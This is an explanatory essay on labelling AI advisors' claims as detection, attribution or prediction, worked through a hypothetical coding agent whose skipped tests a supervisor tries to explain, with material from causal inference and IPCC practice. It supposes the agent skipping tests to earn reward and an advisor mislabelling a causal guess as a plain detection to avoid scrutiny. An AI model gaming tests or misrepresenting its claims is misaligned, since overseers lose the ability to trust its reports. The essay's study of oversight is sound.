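# Should AI Advisors Label Claims as Detection, Attribution or Prediction?

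## Detection, attribution and prediction: three kinds of claim

An AI advisor is an AI system whose output informs a person's decision. It can report that a pattern is present in data (detection), give a cause for it (attribution) and forecast what comes next (prediction), often in a single confident paragraph. These claims rest on different evidence, and wrongly acting on one has different consequences for each kind. One proposal for helping readers is to have the advisor label each claim by kind.

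Suppose a company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software with little human help. An AI advisor reviews the agent's logs for a human supervisor. It writes that skipped tests rose from 40 to 70 per 1,000 runs after 3 March, that a new reward setting caused the rise, and that the rate will reach 85 per 1,000 in April. (A reward setting determines which behaviour earns the agent a high score in training. If it favours speed, skipping a slow test may pay.)

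In response to the detection claim, the supervisor would pull a sample of runs from before and after 3 March, rerun the tests that the agent skipped, and perhaps hold back a release. If the count is wrong, for example because the logging software began to record skips that it used to miss, the company loses some engineers' time and ships late. The attribution claim would then be false too, because it gives a cause for a rise that didn't happen.

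Acting on the attribution claim, the supervisor would switch the reward setting back. If the rise is real but the setting didn't cause it, the company loses any benefit from the setting and leaves the real cause in place. Worse, the supervisor may stop looking for that cause, and the agent will keep skipping tests while everyone thinks the problem is fixed.

A supervisor acting on the prediction claim would book extra reviewers for April. If the rate stays at 70, some of them will sit idle, and if it climbs to 120, unreviewed code will pile up. The April logs will show how good the forecast was, but waiting for a particular date will not settle the attribution claim. If the supervisor has switched the setting back in the meantime, however, the conditions the forecast depended on have changed, so a rate of 45 in April would not show that 85 was a bad forecast in March.

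The supervisor in this story is an overseer, a person responsible for accepting, questioning or rejecting what an AI system reports or does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the job into monitoring (searching for signs of risk or faulty behaviour) and intervention. The detection claim mostly helps with monitoring, while the attribution claim helps with intervention because it identifies what to change. The supervisor oversees two systems, the coding agent and the advisor that reports on it.

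### What each kind covers

A detection claim states that a pattern or change is present in the data and gives no cause. An attribution claim states that something caused, or contributed to, a pattern or event. A prediction claim concerns something that nobody has yet observed, usually a future outcome. The pairing of "detection" with "attribution" comes from climate science, where the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) treats showing that the climate has changed and establishing why as separate objectives. (The IPCC is the United Nations panel that assesses climate research.)

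Statisticians make nearly the same distinctions under other names. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, sort data science work into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. Counterfactual prediction estimates what would have happened under different conditions, such as a population's death rate if everyone had been screened for colorectal cancer. They show why the distinctions matter with an algorithm that predicts which patients with heart failure will die within five years. A past hospital stay may help predict death, but nobody would try to save lives by keeping patients out of hospital.

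The statisticians' categories do not fit the three kinds of claim exactly. A causal analysis in their sense usually goes from a cause to its effects, while an attribution claim goes from an effect to its cause. *A multilevel Bayesian approach to climate-fueled migration and conflict* separates these as "what if" and "why" questions. The advisor's sentence about the reward setting answers a "why" question, but the supervisor's decision depends on a "what if" question, whether the rate will fall if the setting is switched back. The two answers usually agree, but they can differ. If the agent has already learned the habit of skipping tests, switching the setting back may do nothing, even if the setting caused the rise.

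A claim that two things are associated is still a detection claim, even when it mentions the suspected cause, as in "runs under the new setting skip more tests than other runs." Colorado State University's *From Question to Evidence*, a lecture for a statistics course, extends prediction to any unknown outcome in a case that nobody has measured, whether or not it lies in the future. An estimate of the skip rate on a server whose logs the advisor has not read would therefore be a prediction claim.

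Wording alone does not determine which kind of claim a statement makes. The lecture points out that three researchers could ask "Do sleep problems predict depression among graduate students?" for different reasons. One might want to report an association, another to identify students at risk, and a third to learn whether better sleep would reduce depression. The lecture recommends asking what the person would do with the answer. The same test works on an AI advisor's output. If the advisor writes that the rise "is linked to" the new setting, and an ordinary supervisor who read this would restore the old setting, then the sentence conveys an attribution claim, whatever its verb. Labelling therefore requires judgement and cannot be done by searching for words like "cause" and "predict".

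Some of an advisor's output falls outside all three kinds. Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, count decision as a separate task, alongside description, prediction, explanation and causal inference. "Switch the setting back" is a recommendation. It depends on an attribution claim, but also on a judgment about how much harm skipped tests do and how valuable the setting is, and labeling the attribution claim would not reveal that judgment.

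Sosa and Betancourt also explain that AI systems make confusion between tasks more likely because the same interface answers different questions with similar confidence and style. Asked who should receive a treatment, a system may recommend the people at highest risk, who are not always the people the treatment would help most. They call a related error target substitution, in which an easier question replaces a harder one. An AI system asked whether a treatment reduces deaths may fit a model that predicts deaths and then report the treatment's weight in that model as if it were the effect, in an answer that looks as finished as a correct one.

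### What a claim-type label is

A claim-type label explicitly marks a statement as detection, attribution or prediction. In the example, the word "Attribution" would appear beside the sentence about the reward setting.

Journalists also use "attribution" to mean naming the source of a statement, and security analysts use it to mean naming who carried out an attack. An advisor that adds "according to the configuration record" names a source but makes no causal claim, so the label "Attribution" would be wrong for a sentence that does only this.

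Other marks on AI output don't show which kind of claim a sentence makes. A confidence level shows how sure the system is, and any kind of claim can have any level. An advisor may be 99% sure of a prediction that April's skip rate will be above zero, and only 60% sure of a detection based on a count from damaged logs. A citation shows where the support for a claim is. A link to the configuration record may prove that the setting changed on 3 March, but a hurried reader may take it as proof that the change caused the rise. An "AI-generated" notice applies equally to all three of the advisor's sentences, so it cannot help the supervisor treat them differently.

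*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), a specification for attaching records of evidence to AI output, stores the confidence that a system declares separately from the confidence that the evidence supports, and records the difference. If a system declares 0.9 but the evidence supports only 0.6, the gap is 0.3. The specification derives a short "epistemic label" from these signals, but states that the label does not itself establish that a claim is correct or that anyone relies on it appropriately. A claim-type label has the same limit, because writing "Attribution" beside a sentence adds no evidence for the cause.

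The closest proposal for AI systems comes from *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of language models that estimate young people's answers to mental-health questionnaires from their social media conversations. The models often turned an event in a conversation into a stronger claim about the person's state of mind. In several cases, a model noted in its reasoning that evidence about causes or experience was missing, then treated that absence as evidence for a low score. The study suggests that a system could separate what it observed, what it inferred and what remained unestablished. This is close to a claim-type label, but "inferred" would cover both the reward setting and the April forecast, which the supervisor needs to check in different ways. The three kinds also have no counterpart to "unestablished", and an advisor that cannot tell why skipped tests rose should have a way to report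 that.

People can label their own claims in much this way. *Closed-loop cognitive state control*, a paper on steering people's mental performance in real time, divides its claims into associational, predictive and causal and lists the evidence that each requires. It acknowledges that existing research best supports the associational claim, although its proposed scheme depends on the causal one. This is useful to readers, who would find it hard to work out if the paper did not state it.

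### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether labels help depends on what overseers do with them, and research on this distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is acting on the advice. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, and an overseer with 10,000 log entries to read may rely on an advisor they do not much trust.

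Relying too much or too little on automation does harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed, until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

Their concept of functional specificity applies directly to claim-type labels. It is the degree to which a person's trust follows the abilities of a system's separate functions rather than the system as a whole. If an advisor's detection claims are right 95% of the time and its attribution claims are right half the time, a supervisor with one overall level of trust will trust the detection claims too little or the attribution claims too much, and probably both. Labels could help the supervisor keep a separate level of trust for each kind of claim, if the supervisor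 can learn how accurate the advisor is on each.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It is a stricter standard than a high rate of good outcomes. A supervisor who accepts all 100 claims from an advisor that is right 90 times gets a good result but shows no ability to identify the ten wrong claims. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and argues that measures of trust do not reveal it. Twenty of those studies recruited novices, so the results may not apply to professional overseers.

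*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes several ways to measure plain reliance. The crudest is to count how often people agree with the AI, because they may have held the same view already. A better measure, the switch fraction, is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is how far a person moves toward the advice, as a share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A supervisor who expected 70 skipped tests per 1,000 runs in April, read the forecast of 85 and settled on 82 has moved 12 of the 15 points, a weight of 0.8. None of these measures shows whether following the advice was wise. To judge that, an experimenter must know which advice was correct, which is much easier for a count or a past forecast than for a claim about causes.

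Calibration is agreement between stated or felt confidence and how often claims prove true. If an advisor attaches 80% to a large number of forecasts and about 80% of the events happen, it is well calibrated at that level. A common way to score forecasts of this sort is the Brier score, which for one yes-or-no event is

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, and the average over many forecasts is what counts, since a single score reveals very little.

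Under this rule, forecasters do best, on average, by giving their real estimate. If the true chance of an event is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.24. Inflating it to 0.8 to sound more decisive gives 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, which is worse. To use the rule, the supervisor would have to ask for the April forecast as an event with a probability, such as an 80% chance that the rate reaches at least 85 per 1,000. The rule also needs a known outcome. April's rate provides one for the forecast, but the logs don't record whether the reward setting caused the rise.

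### Three questions for the evidence

The case for claim-type labels depends on whether people need them, whether a model can apply them correctly, and whether anyone can tell when a label is deceptive. No known experiment has put the full three-way label on an AI advisor's output and measured what overseers then did, so the evidence has to come from research on related problems.

People need the label only if they would otherwise confuse the three kinds of claim. If a supervisor already reads "rose after 3 March" and "caused the rise" as different claims and acts on them differently, the label is clutter. If the supervisor confuses the two, the label might prevent a serious mistake, though it might also make a weak claim seem more rigorous than it is.

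To apply the label correctly, a model has to determine what readers will take a sentence to mean and whether the available evidence supports that kind of claim, not just sort sentences by their verbs.

A system that benefits when people accept its output has an incentive to lie by labeling a guess about causes as a detection, because a detection sounds like a plain report of the logs and people question it less. A supervisor who sees only the finished note would be unlikely to notice.

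## What evidence each kind of claim needs

A supervisor who knows what evidence each kind of claim requires could catch a guess about causes that is labeled "Detection". The requirements differ enough that, in the example of the skipped tests, the advisor's count and forecast can both be right while the cause it gives is wrong.

### The skipped tests in numbers

Suppose the logs cover 1,000 runs before 3 March and 1,000 after, and that in each run the agent either skips a test or doesn't. It skipped one in 40 of the earlier runs (4%) and 70 of the later ones (7%), a rise of 3 percentage points. As a count of what the logs contain, this needs only accurate logs. But the supervisor wants to know whether the agent now tends to skip more, and even an unchanged agent would not skip exactly 40 tests in every 1,000 runs. The standard error, a measure of how much chance could move the difference,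 is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. Here it is √(0.04 × 0.96/1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93/1,000), or about 1 percentage point. A 95% interval reaches about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 1 to 5 points. Zero lies outside it, which makes chance a poor explanation for the rise.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If 30 of the later skips came from one broken project that the agent retried 30 times, the real uncertainty is much larger. The number of measures the advisor checked also matters. If it checked 100 measures of the agent's behaviour and none had really changed, about five would still have a 95% interval that excludes zero, and an advisor that reported only those five would be reporting noise.

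None of this is evidence about the cause. Suppose a new project in early March brought harder tasks and also prompted the engineers to change the reward setting. Suppose also that the agent skips a test in 2.5% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones under either reward setting.

| Period | Easy tasks | Skips in easy tasks | Hard tasks | Skips in hard tasks | Total skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 March, old setting | 800 | 20 | 200 | 20 | 40 |
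| After 3 March, new setting | 400 | 10 | 600 | 60 | 70 |
| April, if 80% of tasks are hard | 200 | 5 | 800 | 80 | 85 |

The share of hard tasks rose from 20% to 60%, which alone raises the overall rate from 4% to 7%. The new project is a confounder, a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, making them move together. More data of the same sort would not reveal the confounder. A million runs in each period would narrow the interval for the rise to between 2.9 and 3.1 points, but the stated cause would still be false.

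If the project keeps growing and 80% of April's tasks are hard, the rate will be 8.5%, as the advisor forecast. A supervisor who judged the whole note by its forecast would conclude that the advisor knew why the agent skips tests. Yet restoring the old setting would change nothing, because the agent would still skip tests 2.5% of the time on easy tasks and 10% on hard ones. A supervisor who tried the old setting and watched the rate could also wrongly credit it with an improvement, because the rate would fall back to 4% if the project happened to end that week.

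To settle the matter, the company could keep two versions of the agent, one trained under each setting, and randomly assign each task to one of them. Hard tasks would then be about equally common in both groups, as would anything else that affects skipping, even if nobody recorded it. If the setting has no effect, both versions will skip a test in about 8.5% of April's runs. The two rates could still differ by chance, by about 2.4 points with 1,000 runs in each group and about 1.2 points with 4,000.

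Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*, explains why this works. Each run has two potential outcomes, one under each setting, and nobody can observe both, so the effect on a single run is unknown. But random assignment lets us use each group's average to estimate what the other group's average would have been under the other setting. Strictly, the experiment measures the effect of being assigned to a version. If engineers moved urgent tasks to the old version, comparing the two groups would no longer show the effect of the setting itself.

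### Three classifications

The statisticians Jeff Leek and Roger Peng distinguish six types of data analysis. The textbook chapter *Types of Questions* illustrates them with diet and viral illness. A descriptive analysis measures how many servings of fruit and vegetables people eat. An exploratory analysis searches for patterns and finds that people who eat more of these foods had fewer illnesses. An inferential analysis checks whether this association holds in a different, representative sample. A predictive analysis forecasts who will eat such a diet next year, and income may help even if nobody knows why. A causal analysis tests whether changing people's diets would change how often they fall ill, on average, and a mechanistic analysis examines how the diet would do this.

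A detection claim can come from any of the first three types. An advisor that finds the rise while searching the logs has done exploratory work. If it then finds the rise again in fresh logs, that work is inferential. "Detection" is an accurate label both times, though the evidence is much stronger the second time. Attribution covers the causal and mechanistic types. If the advisor adds that the agent skips tests because the new setting rewards speed, it is claiming a mechanism. A randomised test that showed the setting increased skipping would not show that the reward for speed was the reason.

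Hernán and colleagues distinguish description, prediction and counterfactual prediction (causal inference) by how much the analyst has to know beforehand. All three tasks need expert knowledge to choose the question and the data, but only causal inference also needs causal knowledge to get from the data to the answer. That knowledge usually takes the form of assumptions that nobody can verify. Hernán and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can measure the accuracy of a causal estimate from observational (non-experimental) data.

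The computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks questions by the information needed to answer them. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, describes three levels, often called the ladder of causation:

- Association concerns what seeing one thing tells us about another. Its notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurs.
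- Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted. Its notation is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone sets x.
- Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a case that in fact went another way, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped a headache.

Answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one. In the logs, P(skip | old setting) is 4%, because the old setting coincided with mostly easy tasks. The supervisor needs P(skip | do(old setting)) for the later period, when 60% of tasks are hard. If task difficulty is the only thing that needs adjusting for, the calculation is

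P(skip | do(old)) = P(skip | old, easy) × P(easy) + P(skip | old, hard) × P(hard)
= 0.025 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.07

This equals the rate under the new setting, so the setting has no effect. The calculation needs runs of both difficulties under both settings. It also assumes there is no other confounder. Pearl shows that the data in such a case can neither support nor refute this assumption.

Adjusting for difficulty can give the wrong answer, and the counts alone would not reveal the error. Suppose the agent chooses its own tasks from a queue, and the new setting leads it to choose harder ones because they earn higher scores. The first two rows of the table would be the same, but the setting would have caused the rise by changing which tasks the agent picks. Restoring the old setting would bring the rate back to 4%. The adjustment would hide this effect. Hernán and colleagues give a medical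 example. Smoking in pregnancy lowers birth weight, and a program that adjusts for birth weight may make smoking appear to protect small babies. The advisor has to know who assigns the tasks before choosing between the two readings of the table.

The classifications line up with the three kinds of claim only roughly:

| Kind of claim | Leek and Peng | Hernán and colleagues | Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|
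| Detection | Descriptive, exploratory, inferential | Description, and prediction for some associations | Association |
| Attribution | Causal, mechanistic | Counterfactual prediction | Intervention for average effects, counterfactuals for single events |
| Prediction | Predictive | Prediction | Association while conditions hold, intervention once someone acts |

Plain association is the hardest to classify. Hernán and colleagues count a simple link between a blood test and death within a week as an early form of prediction. Raita, Camargo and colleagues (2021), in *Big Data, Data Science, and Causal Inference*, also group association with prediction, on the bottom rung of Pearl's ladder. But *EIC (Expert Information Criterion) not AIC* (2020), a guide for biologists, treats association as a separate, fourth task.

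Attribution spans two of Pearl's levels because it is easier to establish what changed a rate than what caused one event. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives a rule for telling the levels apart. A question belongs to the intervention level if it can be answered from the separate distributions of outcomes under each treatment, and to the counterfactual level if the answer depends on how the two outcomes are related in the same case. Random assignment lets researchers estimate only the separate distributions.

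Suppose a randomised test found 40 skips in 1,000 runs under the old setting and 70 in 1,000 under the new one. If the new setting never prevents a skip, then about 40 of the 70 would have happened anyway and it caused the other 30, or 43%. But the totals would be the same if it prevented all 40 of those and caused 70 different ones. The test would establish that the new setting raises the skip rate, but the probability that it caused any particular skip could be anywhere from 43% to 100%.

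The advisor's sentence is about a rate, but it compares runs that have already happened under the new setting with how those same runs would have gone under the old one. Wu and Wang note that this kind of effect, called the average effect on the treated, can be placed at either level depending on the convention, and that people who place it differently need not disagree about how to estimate it.

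### When a forecast needs a cause

According to Hernán and colleagues, automating a prediction requires a large set of past cases, an algorithm that learns to get from inputs to outputs, and a measure of its errors. When predicting infant deaths from pregnancy records, for example, a model can use any inputs that come before the outcome, whether or not they cause it.

An advisor could therefore forecast how often the agent skips tests with the rule "4% under the old setting, 7% under the new one". The rule works as long as the new setting coincides with a 60% share of hard tasks, because the setting is a marker for the project. If the supervisor restores the old setting while the project continues, the rule gives 4%, but the agent still skips tests in 7% of runs. Pearl gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop cannot learn this from past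 sales at high prices, because the market conditions that led to those prices may have been different.

Sosa and Betancourt treat prediction and causal analysis as separate mathematical problems. The goal in prediction is to find the function f that minimizes the expected error E[ℓ(Y, f(X))], where X is the inputs, Y the outcome and ℓ a penalty for being wrong. A causal analysis may instead estimate E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the average difference between the outcomes with and without a treatment. In the example, knowing the setting reduces the forecasting error even though the setting's average effect is zero.

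Knowing a cause does not guarantee a good forecast either. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) observes that many disciplines assume a model that explains well must also predict well. If the reward setting did add 3 points, an advisor that knew this but ignored the changing mix of tasks would still make a wrong forecast for April.

Hernán and colleagues allow an exception for systems whose rules are known. A program that plays the board game Go can predict the position after any move, including moves it does not make, so the difference between prediction and causal inference stops mattering. In medicine, nobody can write down the rules that connect a drug dose to a patient's death, or treat the same patient again from the same starting point. A coding agent lies in between. Its engineers can't write down its rules, but they can run it on the same task thousands of times under either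 setting, so they can get causal evidence much more easily than doctors can.

Because supervisors usually act on forecasts, "the rate will reach 85" is incomplete until the advisor adds what it assumes the supervisor will do.

### Are three types enough?

In June 2025 *Statistics in Medicine* published an exchange on whether every research question is descriptive, predictive or causal. In *On the Uses and Abuses of Regression Models*, Carlin and Moreno‐Betancur (2025) argued that it is hard to conceive of any other purpose, and any question that seems to fit none of the three needs more thought. They blamed much bad research on ignoring the distinction. Of 57 papers from one month of three clinical journals, 36 used regression, a method that relates an outcome to one or more other variables, and they judged that 25 of those misused it. Both are critics of current practice, so the count reflects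 their view of how common the problem is.

Detection already involves statistical inference, as the interval for the rise in skipped tests did. This is a weak objection to the classification, because Hernán and colleagues accept that all three tasks often need such inference. Watson, Glass and Petito (2025) draw a better distinction in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, where they write that descriptive studies summarise the real world and causal inference summarises counterfactual worlds.

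The same number can be used to support a descriptive or a causal claim. Carlin and Moreno‐Betancur discuss a study of 180 children with urinary infections, in which infected kidneys were on average 4.1 mm longer than uninfected ones. They call the study descriptive because the doctors wanted to interpret later scans of the children's growth. Their *Rejoinder to Commentaries* (2025) adds that the question would have been causal if the doctors had wanted to know how better control of infections would affect kidney size. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a statistics text, also separates descriptive, causal and predictive targets and accepts that they can overlap.

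Diagnosis is a harder case. An advisor might report that a coding agent has learned to avoid slow tests, or that it is hiding failures, but no log directly records such a present state. Hernán and colleagues class the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from photographs as prediction, because a program maps an image to a diagnosis. Pearl likewise puts what a symptom reveals about a disease on the bottom rung of his ladder of causation. That works for eye disease because 54 specialists had classified more than 120,000 images, so the program's makers could check its diagnoses against theirs. Nobody has a comparable set of verified cases of what a coding agent is trying to do, and a supervisor who sees the label "Prediction" may wait for a later outcome to confirm the diagnosis when none will.

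Gelman's *On the uses and abuses of regression models* (2024), a blog post about a draft of Carlin and Moreno‐Betancur's paper, offers a different set of three tasks: generalising from a sample to a population, from a control group to a treatment group, and from observed data to underlying constructs. The third task is measurement, and a diagnosis fits under it. The detection, attribution and prediction scheme has no category for measurement. That is a gap for anyone overseeing AI systems, because hidden tendencies are among the things they most want to know about.

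"Undo the change and the rate will fall" is both an attribution and a prediction. Carlin and Moreno‐Betancur concede in their rejoinder that "prediction under intervention" overlaps two of their types, and they treat it as causal inference to be judged by how well it predicts. But the prediction can fail even when the attribution is correct. Suppose the new setting adds 3 points to the rate, the supervisor removes it, and the share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 80% in the same month. The rate climbs from 7% to 8.5%, although it would have reached 11.5% if the setting had stayed. A more careful advisor would write that the rate will be 3 points lower than it would otherwise be. The supervisor can check that claim only by keeping some runs on the new setting for comparison.

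Sauerbrei, Ambrogi and colleagues (2025), in *Regression Models*, replied that three purposes "are not sufficient in many scenarios". One of their examples is early research, which looks for factors that might be relevant when little is known. AI advisors often do this kind of work, such as searching logs for factors associated with skipped tests. Carlin and Moreno‐Betancur answered that such studies usually lack a clear question, and Carlin (2025) extended this argument in *"Identifying variables that independently predict…" is not a well-defined research task*. Whether a factor counts as an "independent" predictor depends on which other variables the analyst includes. In the running example, the reward setting predicts skipped tests independently of everything else in the model, but the association disappears once someone adds task difficulty. A supervisor therefore can't safely use an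 advisor's claim that "the new setting independently predicts skipped tests", whatever label it carries.

Two other commentators, Vansteelandt and Steen, suggested a continuum of purposes. Carlin and Moreno‐Betancur rejected this as likely to cause confusion, and argued that a question can always be assigned to a type by considering how people will use the answer. Platt, in *Regression—A Means, Not an End* (2025), and Shmueli, in *To Explain, to Predict, or to Describe* (2025), both endorsed the three types. Shmueli also suggested looking at the actions that will follow.

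Carlin and Moreno‐Betancur, who defend the three types, confine causal inference to "what if" questions and doubt that statistical analysis can discover causes. That would leave no room for the advisor's claim about why skipped tests rose. Watson and colleagues defend such backward-looking claims as inference to the best explanation, in which researchers list the plausible explanations for a pattern, test what else each one implies, and keep the one that best fits all the evidence. If the setting changed how the agent handles a given task, skipping should have risen within easy tasks, hard tasks or both. If the agent was instead given harder tasks, skipping should not have changed within either group. If the logging software was at fault, the old logs should have missed skips, which engineers can check by rerunning old jobs. These checks provide weaker evidence than a randomised test, but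 much stronger evidence than the fact that two things happened in the same week.

### Sorting claims by what would show them false

One way to handle the overlaps is to ask what would show a claim to be false. A recount of the logs could refute "skipped tests rose", and April's count could refute "the rate will reach 85". A recount could also refute "the new setting caused the rise" by showing that there was no rise, but if the rise is real, refuting that claim requires comparing runs that differ only in the setting. A claim is therefore an attribution if it could still be false when every past and future observation is just as the advisor reported it. The advisor's sentence about the reward setting is an attribution by this rule, because in the example the rise is real and the forecast comes true, but the setting did nothing.

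The rule helps with sentences that combine different kinds of claim. "Undo the change and the rate will fall" contains a forecast, which the supervisor can test against the next month's logs, and a causal claim, which needs a comparison group. The rule also helps with claims about hidden states. An advisor that reports that the agent is hiding failures would have to say what finding would prove the report wrong. If it can't, the supervisor learns that the claim may be untestable.

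Sorting claims by refutation and sorting them by use sometimes give different labels. A recount could refute "runs under the new setting skip more tests", so it counts as a detection claim by the first method, even if the supervisor treats it as a reason to restore the old setting. The first method identifies the evidence the sentence needs as written, while the second identifies the evidence it needs given what people do with it. The advisor should rewrite any sentence that gets different labels under the two methods, whichever label it carries.

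The refutation test is of little use for attribution claims unless something can refute them. Random assignment can test claims about averages. *Statistical Models Answer the Fundamental Clinical Question and Provide Clinical Trial Estimands* (2026), an article on clinical trials, therefore goes too far in holding that causal methods rely on counterfactuals that no data inform, except in crossover studies, where each patient receives both treatments in turn. Its objection is much stronger for claims about single events, such as whether the setting caused the skip in one particular run. Even for these, engineers who have kept both versions of the agent can run something close to a crossover study by giving each version the same task from the same starting point. If the agent's behaviour involves chance, they will have to repeat the run many times, and they will learn how often each version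 skips the test, but not whether the setting caused the skip in the original run.

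## How climate science, intelligence analysis and medicine mark the difference

Some professions use written rules for causal claims they can seldom test directly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) separates detection from attribution and rates how certain its findings are. US intelligence agencies separate information from assumptions and judgments, and some medical journals allow causal wording only in reports of randomised trials.

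Years of practice in these fields show whether people can follow such rules, how the meanings of terms drift, and how writers get around the rules. But no known study has given marked reports to some policymakers or doctors and unmarked ones to others, so we don't know whether the rules improved anyone's decisions. The writers are also people rather than AI systems, and none of the rules requires them to label every claim as detection, attribution or prediction.

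### The climate panel's definitions

In 2007 the IPCC kept the definition of detection that it had used in 2001, and the *Glossary* for its sixth assessment has nearly the same wording. Scientists detect a change when they show that the climate has changed "in some defined statistical sense", without giving a reason for the change. They have to show that natural fluctuations alone would be unlikely to produce it, for example that the chance of their doing so is below 10%.

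This standard is stricter than the one the rise in skipped tests met. The interval of 1 to 5 points made chance in individual runs a poor explanation for the rise, but a climate scientist would also ask how much the monthly rate varies when nobody changes the agent. If demanding projects come and go, and the rate reached 7% in three of the previous ten months, the rise in March is not unusual. The count would be correct, but it would not qualify as detection of a change by the climate standard.

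The glossary defines attribution as evaluating how much each of several causes contributed to a change or event, "with an assessment of confidence". By this definition, "a new reward setting caused the rise" is only part of an attribution. The advisor would also have to estimate how much the harder tasks and the logging software contributed, and rate its confidence in the result.

The glossary has two terms for statements about the future. A climate prediction is an estimate of what will actually happen, perhaps over the next season or decade, starting from a particular state of the climate. A climate projection is an estimate of how the climate would respond to a scenario that may never happen, such as a certain path of greenhouse gas emissions. The advisor's forecast of 85 skips per 1,000 runs is closer to a projection, because it holds only if the new project keeps growing until 80% of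 the tasks are hard. If the company cancels the project and the rate drops to 40, the projection was not wrong, but a supervisor who took it for a prediction will have booked reviewers who aren't needed.

### How scientists attribute a single event

Climate scientists now routinely make causal claims about single events, the kind that is hardest to establish. Suppose a city has just had three days above 40 °C. Scientists start by defining the event precisely, for example as "at least three days in a row above 40 °C in this city". They use weather records and climate models to estimate p₁, the chance of such an event in any one year of today's climate. Then they estimate p₀, the chance in a climate without human warming. Nobody can observe that climate today, so they run the models again without human emissions, or use the past relationship between local heat and global temperature to work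 back to a cooler world. They also check whether the models reproduce past heatwaves, and drop those that do it badly. The result is usually a ratio:

probability ratio = p₁ / p₀

If the models produce 100 such heatwaves in 1,000 simulated years with human warming and 20 in 1,000 years without it, then p₁ is 10%, p₀ is 2% and the ratio is 5, so warming has made the heatwave five times as likely. The fraction of attributable risk, 1 − p₀/p₁, is 80%. The same formula gave the 43% in the randomised test of the reward setting. As in that test, the result is a minimum, here for the probability that this particular heatwave needed human warming. The probability is higher if warming sometimes prevents such heatwaves.

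With counts this small, chance in the simulations leaves a 95% interval for the ratio of about 3 to 8. The interval doesn't cover errors in the models, which are a bigger worry because the models take the place of a randomised test's comparison group. Defining the event over two days instead of three, or over a region instead of a city, would also give a different ratio for the same week of weather.

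An advisor could use this form for the skipped tests. It would have better evidence than climate scientists do, because engineers can run the agent under the old setting instead of simulating it. If the advisor had reported that "the new setting makes a skip 1.0 times as likely on the same tasks," meaning the setting had no effect on skipping, the supervisor would have avoided a pointless change.

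Readers can confuse the categories even when scientists define them carefully. *Emergence vs Detection & Attribution* (Rice, 2025) describes a claim, common among climate sceptics, that scientists can't yet attribute changes in most types of extreme weather to human influence. People who make this claim often cite a table from the IPCC's sixth assessment, but the table is about emergence, which is whether a change has grown large compared with natural variation. Warming can contribute to a change long before it emerges.

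### Likelihood, confidence and what readers make of them

The IPCC marks certainty separately from the kind of claim. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. The likelihood scale puts probabilities into words. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, and reflects the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. IPCC authors must not treat confidence as a probability. If they give a probability without a confidence level, readers can assume that confidence is high or very high.

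When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only that, without assigning a likelihood or a confidence level. They may not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. They can therefore say that something remains unestablished, but detection, attribution and prediction labels provide no way to do so. An advisor that knows only that the setting and the skip rate changed in the same week should report that the evidence is limited, rather than give a 50% chance that the setting was responsible.

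The guidance also tells authors to rate a finding separately from any other finding it depends on. The forecast "If you restore the old setting, the rate will fall" depends on the attribution that the new setting caused the rise. An advisor following the guidance would rate both, so the supervisor could see when a confident forecast depended on a weak attribution.

Neither scale shows which kind of claim a sentence makes. The IPCC's 2007 report used "very likely" for both a forecast that heatwaves will become more frequent and a comparison of past temperatures. It used "likely" for both an estimate of ancient sea levels and a claim that human influence has made the hottest nights hotter.

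These sentences come from an experiment in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009). For each of 13 sentences based on the report, 223 volunteers estimated the probability the report's authors had in mind and gave a lowest and highest plausible value. One group saw no definitions, another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term.

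Only 3% of the 65 people without definitions gave a range for "very likely" that lay wholly above 90%, compared with 6% of the 67 who could consult the table. For "unlikely", the figures were 9% and 24%. This measure is strict, since a single low bound puts someone outside the official range, but people's best estimates were also too close to 50%. *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed the data and found that negative wording made people's judgments worse.

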